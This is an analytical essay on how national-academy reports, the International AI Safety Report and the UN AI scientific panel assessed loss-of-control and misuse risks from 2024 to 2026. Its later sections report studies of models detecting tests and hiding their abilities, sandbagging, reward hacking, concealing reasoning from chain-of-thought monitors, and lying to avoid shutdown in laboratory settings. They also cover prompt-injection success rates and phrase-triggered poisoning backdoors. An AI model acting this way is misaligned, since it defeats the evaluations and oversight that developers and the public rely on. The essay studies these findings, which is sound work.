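If a national academy publishes several reports on AI that hardly mention loss of control, its experts may consider the danger small, the statement of task may have excluded the subject, or the academies' rules may have kept the committee from going beyond the evidence. The full statement of task for the safety-critical study and the charges for the other studies help to distinguish these explanations.

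| US report | Question the committee had to answer | Most likely reason for the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Work, 2017 | How might automation and other information technology affect the US workforce? | The task |
| Work, 2024 | How does AI affect the US workforce, now and in future? | The task |
| Life sciences, 2025 | How might biological AI tools and data affect biosecurity? | The task |
| Safety-critical systems, 2025 | How can engineers make machine learning trustworthy where failure causes harm? | The task and the committee's definition of safety |

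The assigned task is enough to explain why the two reports on work did not assess loss of control. The 2024 committee acknowledged that AI had "profound implications" for democracy, geopolitics and national security, among other things, but left them out because Congress had asked about the economy and jobs. That omission is hard to read as a judgement that AI poses no danger to democracy, and the same applies to loss of control. The committee also supported alignment research, which suggests that its members did not dismiss the risk.

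The life-sciences committee had to assess the danger of people misusing a tool or of research going wrong. Loss of control is a different danger, and specialised design tools would be an unlikely source of it.

The fourth case is less clear. The committee was asked to study trustworthiness, especially that of "very large or complex models", and how monitoring could let human operators take "fail-safe action". It could have considered whether a capable system might resist being switched off, but it limited safety to physical harm and concentrated on machines such as vehicles and robots, leaving chatbots aside. That definition does not strictly exclude loss of control, since an AI system that ran a power grid against its operators' wishes could cause physical harm. But the main problems the committee described are errors, unfamiliar conditions, opacity and attacks, and none of these involves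 a system with an aim of its own.

The committee therefore had some choice about what to cover. It wrote that leaving out the broader concerns of "AI safety" did not imply that they did not deserve "urgent and serious consideration". Its examples of those concerns were privacy, security, fairness, inequality and ethics, but not loss of control. The members may have thought loss of control too speculative, or they may have been thinking like safety engineers, who start from the ways in which a component can fail. The reason is not clear from the text, and the report cannot be cited as a finding that the risk is small.

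The committees' tasks explain what these four reports omit better than the rule about evidence does. The 2024 committee discussed a scenario in which AI outcompetes people at nearly everything, and even judged how likely it was, although there was no direct evidence for it. It could do so because the scenario bore on its question about work. Committees can evidently speculate when the subject falls within their task.

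Rules about evidence probably matter more earlier, when the academies decide which studies to undertake. They turn down subjects with too little evidence, avoid work that would require value judgements or looks like advocacy, and want a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on the advice. A proposed study of loss of control could fail on any of these grounds, or nobody may have offered to pay for one.

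## The International AI Safety Report: from the 2024 interim text to the 2026 edition

The National Academies' committees rarely discussed loss of control because nobody had asked them to, but the International AI Safety Report has covered it from the start. Its five texts, published between May 2024 and February 2026, show how the wording on this danger changed over that period.

### Who writes the report and who has the last word

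The countries at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, along with the European Union and the United Nations, agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The Bletchley Declaration singled out dangers at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity, but also acknowledged wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. The British government commissioned the report, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

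Later summits have set the report's deadlines, whether or not the evidence has settled by then. The interim edition came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025, and the second shortly before the Delhi summit in February 2026.

Yoshua Bengio has chaired the work throughout. He won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and has warned since the launch of ChatGPT that AI could threaten humanity's existence. His many co-authors and advisers may limit how much this opinion shapes the text. The interim edition had 75 contributing experts, the first full edition had 96 and the second had more than 100. Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich, who have described the long-term danger quite differently, were senior advisers on all five texts.

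More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Outside specialists read early drafts before the country nominees and other reviewers saw a combined draft. The nominees give only technical feedback, and none can veto a sentence.

In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explained that he and the secretariat had tried to reach consensus among the nominees, and that any nominee who still disagreed could have a note printed at the back. The later full editions list no section for such notes in their tables of contents.

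The interim team also kept companies out, to avoid conflicts of interest. Bengio reversed this for the next edition because companies drive most advances in AI and do much of the research on its risks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the January 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined the list of reviewers in 2026. This probably gave the writers more information, but it also let companies comment on assessments of their own products.

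### Loss of control in five texts

The interim report of May 2024 described loss of control as a future in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" AI systems, even if they are clearly causing harm. It reported "broad consensus" that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, and elsewhere called the risk from them negligible. Companies were starting to build AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, but these could still do very little.

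Nobody had observed a loss of control, so the International AI Safety Report relied on theory and small examples. In theory, a capable system pursuing almost any goal has reason to resist correction, an argument Conitzer and Russell also made for the AAAI. The report noted a weakness in the mathematical versions of this argument, which is that most of the proofs assume a randomly chosen goal, while developers have considerable influence over the goals of a real system.

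The interim report's examples included reward hacking, such as chatbots learning to agree with a user's opinion, whether or not it was true, because this brought better feedback. Some research suggested that more capable systems engage in reward hacking more, since they can find more loopholes. But better training had made some recent systems easier to control, and the report left open which tendency would prove stronger. It also distinguished loss of control from catastrophe, noting that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

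The International AI Safety Report said that experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. Some found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others regarded it as a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The report saw little prospect of settling the matter soon, because researchers had no agreed method for estimating the probability. It noted that several hundred AI researchers had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but that the statement did not refer to loss of control.

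*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, repeated the "broad consensus" about current systems but described the disagreement slightly differently. It now concerned loss of control "within the next several years", and the risk that some experts had considered "low-likelihood" had become "modest-likelihood". The change may only be stylistic, but a modest chance within a few years is more worrying than a low chance of ever happening, so it could reflect a real increase in concern. The new evidence was "modest further advancements" in programming, using computers autonomously, breaking into digital systems and finding ways to evade human oversight.

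The writers finished the report on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI released early test results for its model o3, and Bengio added a note in his own name. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He said the results were relevant to several risks, including loss of control, but that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new or immediate dangers.

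Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report: First Key Update* (October 2025) gave no verdict on whether current systems could escape control. Its section on monitoring and control dealt mainly with models that can tell when they are being tested and then behave differently. It said this "potentially raises the risk" of people losing control of a system after its release. It cited a small number of laboratory demonstrations, including models that underperformed during assessments, and other research finding that these abilities were not yet good enough to cause harm in use. It no longer described opposing groups of experts, but reported "significant uncertainty" about whether models would behave the same way outside the laboratory.

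Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) followed a month later. It focused on safeguards and did not assess loss of control separately. It warned that autonomous systems are harder to oversee because they act quickly and in complex surroundings. Some developers had begun to require a user's approval before an agent carried out its plan. The update reported disagreement about whether current safeguards were "appropriate or sufficient".

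The November update also described a problem with reading a model's chain of thought, a promising method of oversight. The chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that many newer models write out before they answer, and developers can check it for signs of trouble. But if developers also train the model on what they find, it may learn to hide the suspicious steps and still produce the unwanted result.

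In the 2026 edition's summary paragraph on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but they no longer mentioned a consensus. They dropped the word "hypothetical" from their definition and added that systems were improving in relevant areas, such as autonomous operation. The paragraph does not mention that experts still disagreed about the likelihood of loss of control. The main new evidence was that it had become "more common" for models to tell tests from real use and to find loopholes in them.

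All three editions contain the same judgement about current systems, but the 2026 evidence makes that judgement less certain. Researchers learn what a model can't do largely by testing it. If a model can recognise a test, a poor result may mean either that it lacks an ability or that it has the ability but did not show it. Bengio and colleagues warned that "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment", yet their summary stated without qualification that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

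### Biological and cyber misuse

The writers' assessments of misuse changed more clearly, as these phrases show.

| Text | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "No strong evidence" that current systems pose this risk | "No substantial evidence" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks |
| January 2025 | "Some ability to provide instructions and troubleshooting guidance" | Capable of "low- and medium-complexity" tasks |
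| October 2025 | "Could soon assist users", on evidence that is "limited and contested" | Can find and repair flaws, with "significant weaknesses" in carrying out whole attacks alone |
| November 2025 | Three developers "could not rule out" misuse | No separate assessment |
| February 2026 | Several developers "could not exclude the possibility" of helping novices | Criminals and state-associated attackers are "actively using" AI |

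The interim report was cautious in its assessment of biological risk because much of the relevant information was already online and the few studies comparing an AI system with an internet search had mixed results. Nobody had yet tested whether AI helped people with practical laboratory work. The January 2025 report cited experiments in which a system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access. One company had responded by raising its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". The October update cited a study in which language models were better at troubleshooting virology experiments than 94% of the specialists tested.

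In 2024, experts were unsure whether AI told people anything that a search engine would not. By 2026 there was better evidence that it did, and experts increasingly disagreed about how far the need for materials would still hold an attacker back, which was hard to judge. Much of the relevant research is classified, so outsiders may not be able to settle this.

The evidence on cyberattacks came from real attackers as well as tests. In May 2024, AI systems could break into a very insecure website but failed at tasks with many steps. By January 2025, an AI system with human help had found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, and state-sponsored groups were exploring the use of AI to survey their targets. The October update cited reports that criminal and state-linked groups were using AI to analyse known flaws and write code for hacking tools. Those reports came from AI companies,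 which can see how people use their products but choose what to publish.

The October update also cited a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective by 2027. The centre uses that phrase to mean a probability of 95–100%. Such calibrated language is rare in the series, and here it is quoted from the centre.

One result sounded more impressive in February than it had in October. In October, Bengio and colleagues reported that an AI system in a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, had found 77% of "synthetic" flaws in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%. In the 2026 summary, an agent in an unnamed competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". This is presumably the same result. If so, the organisers had planted the flaws, but a reader of the summary could easily think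 they were accidental.

None of the editions settles whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Defenders have to find and fix every flaw because an attacker needs only one. But an attack usually takes several steps, and the defender may notice any of them.

### Reasoning models and longer tasks

Much of the progress behind the revisions came from reasoning models. Earlier models answered at once. Developers then began to reward models during training for solving problems correctly, and to give them more computing power when they answered. The newer models can use their chain of thought to compare several approaches before they settle on an answer. Bengio and colleagues gave these results in October 2025:

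| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions in over 100 subjects | Under 5% (models of early 2024) | About 26% (August 2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified: real programming problems | Almost 0% (early 2024), 40% (late 2024) | Over 60% (mid-2025) |
| Length of task that AI completes half the time | 18 minutes | Over 2 hours (a year later) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Inconsistent results in mathematics | Five of six problems, a gold-medal score (July 2025) |

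Researchers measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. The third row gives the length at which the AI system succeeds on half the tasks and fails on the other half. It rose from 18 minutes to two hours, doubling roughly every four and a half months.

Four months later, in the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In the accompanying press release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report mentioned tasks of "multiple hours". All three statements can be true, because a system can attempt long tasks but be reliable only on shorter ones. Without that distinction, a reader comparing the October and February figures would think AI had got worse.

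AI agents did much worse on tasks closer to ordinary work. In October the best ones completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer service simulation and 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software company. The best model succeeded at only 12% of open-ended jobs on the web, such as planning a trip. In large workplace experiments, programmers with AI tools completed 26% more tasks, but in a smaller study 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they used them.

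### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a system's pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice.

Test results can overstate a system's abilities. Some models have seen the questions during training. One analysis found that up to 35% of the text in their answers on SWE-bench Verified matched the benchmark word for word, compared with 18% on similar tests. Scores on some reasoning tests fell by as much as 65% when researchers reworded the questions. Even a fair test usually has clear questions and correct answers, which much real work lacks.

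Test results can also make a system look too safe, if a model recognises the test and hides what it can do. A developer that relies on such results may release a dangerous product, whereas a company that relies on inflated scores may buy a disappointing one. In both cases, a score alone is less informative than people might think.

Most of the evidence for models hiding their abilities still comes from laboratories. Bengio told reporters in February 2026 that the difference between models' behaviour in tests and in use was "not a coincidence", and that researchers had established this by reading chains of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes down. His own team had warned in October that these steps do not always match the model's actual reasoning, so this evidence is useful but not conclusive.

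### Companies that could not rule out dangerous help

In 2025 three developers added safeguards to new models because of what the models might know about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not establish that Claude 4 Opus had crossed its threshold for stronger protection, but it could not rule out that further tests would show that it had. OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It had no definitive evidence that the models could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could not rule this out. Google DeepMind went a little further and judged that the technical knowledge of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was an early warning sign.

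In November, Bengio and colleagues wrote that all three companies had been unable to rule out misuse. This description fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than Google DeepMind, which, according to the October update, made its decision after a positive finding.

The companies' decisions are evidence of concern, since additional safeguards cost money and may annoy customers. They are weaker evidence that the models are dangerous, because a company with poor tests may be unable to rule out a danger that its model does not pose. If models learn to recognise tests, developers should find it harder to rule anything out, and such announcements could become more frequent even if the underlying risk does not rise.

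The November update reported that attackers who had ten tries could get past a new model's defences about half the time with prompt injection, which means writing an input designed to make the model ignore its safeguards. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. The success rate over ten tries had been falling slightly, but in one study volunteers still found more than 60,000 successful attacks. Another study showed that 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could be enough to make it misbehave when it met a particular phrase.

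By then, at least 12 companies had published or announced a safety framework, a document that sets out how they will test and control their most capable models. This was more than double the number at the start of 2025. Most of the measures were voluntary. The International AI Safety Report cited research finding that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly and had done worst on protecting their models from theft.

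### The evidence dilemma

The companies had to decide before they knew whether their models were dangerous. Governments often face the same choice between acting too early and waiting too long, because AI can improve suddenly while studies of its effects take time. The International AI Safety Report called this an "evidence dilemma" in January 2025.

In May 2024, the interim report found "no strong evidence" of danger from biological misuse. By the end of 2025, three leading developers had themselves adopted special safeguards against it. A government that had required such safeguards in May 2024 might look wise now, but its rules would have achieved little if later research showed that novices still fail in the laboratory even with a chatbot's help.

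The International AI Safety Report 2025 described two ways to make the dilemma less severe. Companies and governments can decide in advance which new evidence will trigger safeguards, much as in the "if-then" approach that the US National Academies recommended for biology. Or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. The first method fails if nobody detects the warning sign. The second may hold back a harmless model because its developer can't prove that it is safe. Both methods depend on tests, so the evaluation gap makes them less reliable.

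The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) described the downside of acting too early in stronger terms than the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition mentioned only ineffective or unnecessary measures, while the 2026 edition said that governments might entrench ineffective measures or even do harm. This is some evidence that the report has not just argued harder for intervention with each edition.

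### What the new formats do to comparisons

The 2024 interim text was titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. This became the subtitle of the *International AI Safety Report* in 2025, and the 2026 edition dropped it. The key updates began in October 2025 because, Bengio wrote, the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication.

The updates are hard to compare with full editions because they cover only areas with significant new evidence. A reader would therefore expect more bad news in an update about risks and more progress in one about safeguards. Neither update gives a verdict on loss of control, but this does not mean that the earlier verdict was withdrawn.

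The team narrowed the focus of the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", explaining that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited. The 2026 edition has sections on eight kinds of risk, down from 13 in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the divide between rich and poor countries in AI research no longer have their own sections.

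The narrower scope gave loss of control more prominence without necessarily reflecting greater concern. The tables of contents allow a rough calculation.

| Edition | Pages on loss of control | Pages on all risks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 3 | 27 | 11% |
| January 2025 | 10 | 96 | 10% |
| February 2026 | 8 | 52 | 15% |

Between 2025 and 2026, the section on loss of control became shorter, but its share of the risk chapter rose by half. A journalist could cite these figures to claim that the experts' interest in the subject had either risen or fallen.

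The 2026 edition also added a less extreme subject, risks to human autonomy. It cited a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. It also estimated that about 490,000 people who show signs of psychosis or mania use ChatGPT each week, but found no clear evidence that chatbots cause such illnesses.

The report also changed how it presented forecasts. The 2024 interim report and the 2025 edition said that experts variously expected slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. The 2026 edition used four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that range from stagnation to faster improvement by 2030. It also added forecasts prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute. Scenarios help governments plan for different futures but don't show how likely each one is, so readers can't tell whether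 the experts thought rapid progress more probable in 2026 than in 2024.

### Which governments backed each edition

Governments back the report mainly by nominating members of its advisory panel. The same 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated members for the 2024 and 2025 editions. The EU and the UN also did so for both, and the OECD joined them in 2025. The 2026 list includes the same three organisations and every earlier country except the United States, whose previous nominee, Saif Khan, worked at its Department of Commerce.

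| Edition | Countries with a nominee | US nominee | Ministers who wrote forewords |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 30 | Yes | Britain, South Korea |
| January 2025 | 30 | Yes | Britain, France |
| February 2026 | 29 | No | Britain, India |

The United States seems to have withdrawn from the report late in the drafting. In November 2025 the report's team still described the panel as having representatives from 30 countries. Bengio said in February 2026 that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Its reasons are not public. It may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

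Its absence does not affect the authority of any particular finding, since the nominees never had to endorse the text. It may matter more for how governments use the report, because many leading AI developers are American and the US government is better placed than most to act on the findings.

The press release for the 2026 edition also went out twice. PR Newswire (2026) distributed it on 3 February, and a new version followed on 5 February under the heading "update for completeness". The chair's office had added a link and a quotation from Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, but had not changed the findings or the description of the advisory panel.

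### Too alarmed or too mild

Only one of the 32 nominees had an objection printed in the 2024 interim report. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, thought its general tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future as open, but feared that its language would make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice of the report.

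The report's scope was partly responsible for this criticism. It examined risks and deliberately did not assess AI's benefits in full, so even a calm account would contain mostly bad news. In a note to the same edition, Bengio wrote that a balanced discussion had been especially important to him.

He remained Ireland's nominee for the January 2025 edition, in which he and his co-authors may have answered Seoighe more directly. One of their key findings began, "AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future." They added that uncertainty can lead to fatalism, which was close to Seoighe's worry, though they did not mention him.

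Seoighe had also asked for a discussion of regulation and for more on education, democracy and the information people rely on. He called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. The team met these requests only in part. It still avoids recommending policies, and in 2026 it left more of the broader social questions to others.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has been much more dismissive of the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. However, he was criticizing Bengio and Hinton's public warnings, not the International AI Safety Report, which has never presented that idea as an agreed finding.

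No nominee complained in print that the interim text was too mild, though government nominees may not be the people most likely to do so. The closest thing to that criticism in the series is Bengio's note on o3, which told readers to bear in mind that AI had "gained capabilities since the report was written". He said that newer evidence had overtaken the report's evidence before publication, but he did not say that his co-authors had been too cautious about the evidence they had.

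## The United Nations: the advisory body of 2024 and the scientific panel of 2026

The United Nations has 193 members, while about 30 countries nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The UN has convened two expert groups on AI. The first, an advisory body, could recommend policies and did so. The second, a scientific panel that published a preliminary report in July 2026, may only assess the evidence.

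### The advisory body and its poll

Secretary-General António Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI began work in October 2023. Its members served in a personal capacity. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body's report, called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand". It sorted risks by whether they might harm individuals, politics and society, the economy, or the environment. The body chose these categories to make policymakers think about who is at risk and who should be accountable for it.

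The lists under these headings include lethal autonomous weapons, "fake friends" and the underuse of AI, but not a loss of control over AI systems. Perhaps this is because the headings were designed to identify vulnerable groups, and a loss of control would endanger everyone. The members wrote elsewhere that nobody understood AI's inner workings well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution".

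In May 2024 the secretary-general's technology office polled 348 experts from 68 countries for the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. They were not a random sample, since the office mostly invited people from its own and the advisory body's networks, then sought out more from under-represented regions. It asked how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months, and listed 14 areas, including these:

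| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination | 67% |
| Harm to workers | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 42% |
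| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

The last two areas were the only ones of the 14 in which fewer than half the experts were concerned. But the question covered only the period to November 2025, so an expert who feared a loss of control in 2035 could truthfully have answered "not concerned".

Experts from outside the UN's Western group of countries were more worried about loss of control than those from inside it. On average, they rated unintended autonomous actions 3.28 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for experts from the Western group.

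The advisory body wanted an international scientific panel because policymakers had trouble telling hype from reality, which gave the big AI companies an advantage over them. The cost of computing power had also moved much basic research into those companies, and scientists in different countries shared too little information. The body proposed a panel of 30 to 50 members, with an initial period of three to five years that the secretary-general could extend, an annual survey of risks and opportunities, and extra reports when new risks emerged. It cited the IPCC and the UN's committee on atomic radiation as precedents, but advised against copying either directly.

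### Forty members and a narrower mandate

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs as needed. It allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, excludes UN employees, and requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest.

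The General Assembly kept the panel out of military AI, and this limit became tighter during the negotiations. The June 2025 draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), stated only that the resolution did not deal with military uses. The July draft extended the limit to the panel's own activities, and the Assembly adopted that wording. The panel therefore can't assess the use of AI in armed conflict, which had come second in the 2024 poll. The advisory body had been free to write that AI should not make decisions to kill.

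More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the General Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but that the United States demanded a recorded vote on the members and objected to the panel's existence. The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations record. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Particle's news summary, *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, reports that the United States argued the panel overreached the UN's mandate, and that Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions.

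Two Americans nonetheless serve on the panel, because members do not represent their governments. In March the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. UN officials support the panel but cannot review or approve its findings.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that nobody was expected to endorse every point. The advisory body had used almost the same disclaimer, with "majority" in place of "broad". The 2026 report includes no votes or notes of dissent, so readers can't see where the 40 members disagreed with each other or how many did. It does show where published studies conflict, for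 example on AI's economic effects, where forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output.

Ressa described the text differently at the launch. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations briefing, she called it "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that 40 people who have to agree move towards the centre, not towards the most alarming claim. This is a plausible account of the drafting, but the disclaimer implies less agreement than she described, since any member could reject a particular sentence and still sign. The members had only about a month and a half to write the text.

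### What the panel wrote about the danger

The panel had the most data on the pace of progress. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, the test of expert questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, top scores rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel took these figures from results published by the company Scale AI and the research organisation Epoch AI.

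It also cited a finding by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. In a year, the length would grow eightfold at the faster rate and just over threefold at the slower one.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was inconsistent about whether progress is speeding up. In its executive summary, it called progress "rapid, and in some areas accelerating". Elsewhere it wrote that progress was "potentially accelerating", and in a third place that measurements "show" acceleration. Ressa told reporters without qualification that the pace was accelerating. The executive summary's wording probably fits the evidence best, since the panel's graphs show faster gains since 2024 on one combined index of about 40 benchmarks and on METR's software tasks. Bengio told the same reporters that there was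 no evidence of a plateau, but that companies' progress could still stall the following month.

The UN's press release contains the best-known wording on safeguards, that current ones "cannot keep pace" with AI's capabilities. Mila, the institute Bengio founded, called this one of the panel's central findings, and IISD (2026), a research institute, repeated it. The panel itself wrote that evaluation methods and governance frameworks "are not keeping pace". "Cannot" suggests that more effort would be useless, but the panel listed measures that could help, such as harder tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. It called the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

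The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was blunter about control, writing that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". A later chapter says, more mildly, that they "remain underdeveloped". The panel also wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't manage this adequately. That passage cites no research. The panel cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, for the related point that the public must largely trust developers' goodwill.

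The evidence on deception is uneven too. The panel wrote that AI models are "capable of active deception" and that this is "increasingly observed in practice". It cited *AI deception*, a 2024 survey of examples by Park, Goldstein and colleagues. The survey can show that models had deceived people by then, but not that they did so more often over the next two years.

The panel cited only the same survey for its claim about models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down". It limited the claim to laboratory settings in the executive summary, but not in the passage that cites the survey. Ressa kept the restriction at the briefing. The restriction should stay, because a laboratory result shows what a model can do under conditions that researchers arranged, and the panel gave no figure for how often any model resists shutdown, in the laboratory or outside it.

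In one case the panel was more cautious than its source. It wrote that models "may understand when they are being tested", but the 2025 paper it cited, by Needham and colleagues, is titled *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. So readers can't judge the strength of the evidence from how firmly the panel worded its claims. The panel also wrote that models could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, with or without being instructed to.

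The panel wrote that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gave no probability or date and did not define "catastrophic". Its first example is misuse by novices, for purposes ranging from fraud to biotechnology. It wrote that AI was lowering the expertise people need for biological and chemical misuse, but that the extent of the risk was still poorly understood.

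The panel had more solid evidence on cybersecurity. Within a few weeks of testing in 2026, advanced models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine. With help from Anthropic's Mythos model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel called this a 1,000% surge, though by its own figures the increase was at least 1,300%. Defenders found and repaired these flaws, so they are evidence that the models have a dangerous ability, not that it has caused a catastrophe.

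### "Cannot guarantee"

The most quoted warning from the launch was that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase, on its own or through malicious users. Some outlets reported this as the panel's finding and others as Bengio's remark.

The remark is Bengio's. The UN press release quotes him directly, and the sentence does not appear in the preliminary report. He didn't repeat it at the briefing, where, according to the UN transcript, he said there were "no known technical guarantees" that AI would follow people's instructions, norms or laws.

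The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came close to Bengio's claim in two separate sentences of its executive summary. One is the sentence about outcomes that "may" be catastrophic. In the other, the panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Bengio combined the two into a claim that neither makes alone. An agent can violate an instruction without causing a catastrophe, for example by deleting the wrong file, and an agent that helps a terrorist may be following its instructions perfectly.

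News coverage also changed the panel's remark about the time left for governments to act. The panel wrote that the window for coordinating global oversight "remains open". On the UN's news site, Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, reported a warning that the window "may not stay that way for long", but those words are not in the report. The Next Web reported in its headline that the window was closing (*UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern*, 2026).

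Readers can easily misread "cannot guarantee" as "is likely", even when the statement is attributed correctly. To guarantee that something won't happen, one must show that its probability is zero or, in engineering, below an agreed limit. On the climate panel's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Someone who can't give the guarantee might think the probability is 90% or one in a million, or might have no idea.

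A hypothetical example shows how much the two statements differ. Suppose an AI agent does nothing dangerous in 3,000 independent tests. If its true rate of dangerous behaviour were one in 1,000, it would still pass all 3,000 about 5% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests with no dangerous behaviour. After only 3,000, it can't guarantee a rate that low, even though it has never seen the agent misbehave and has no reason to call misbehaviour likely. If the agent can tell when it is being tested, the developer can't rely on the one-in-1,000 figure either.

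Hardly anyone can prove that a powerful tool will never contribute to a disaster, so Bengio's sentence, taken literally, would be true of many technologies. It is more informative if "guarantee" has the engineer's meaning of evidence that a risk is acceptably small. On that reading, Bengio was pointing out that nobody has produced such evidence for AI, which is a good reason to ask for better tests but is not a forecast. The panel noted that AI has nothing like the rigorous independent testing of medicines and aircraft.

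He also avoided forecasting at the briefing. When asked about urgency, he described a scenario in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one, at increasing speed. He called it plausible and said the world was not ready for it. He said some people in AI companies thought it might be 18 months or two years away, but that he was "agnostic" and could not predict the timing.

### Geneva and after

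The panel presented its findings to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The dialogue's co-chairs counted more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, put the number of countries at more than 170 in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). Guterres opened the meeting by warning that AI was advancing "at runaway speed", as quoted in ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

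Delegates seem to have talked more about access to AI than about control over it. CADE lists the summary's recurring themes as the divide between countries, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation. Bengio had noticed the same interest in June, when he and Ressa met the General Assembly and member states asked many questions about the AI divide and the concentration of power. This interest isn't surprising, since by the panel's figures the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving 10% for everyone else. Developing countries had also been among the panel's strongest supporters. In February, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, welcomed the list of members and regretted that anyone had called a vote (Group of 77, 2026).

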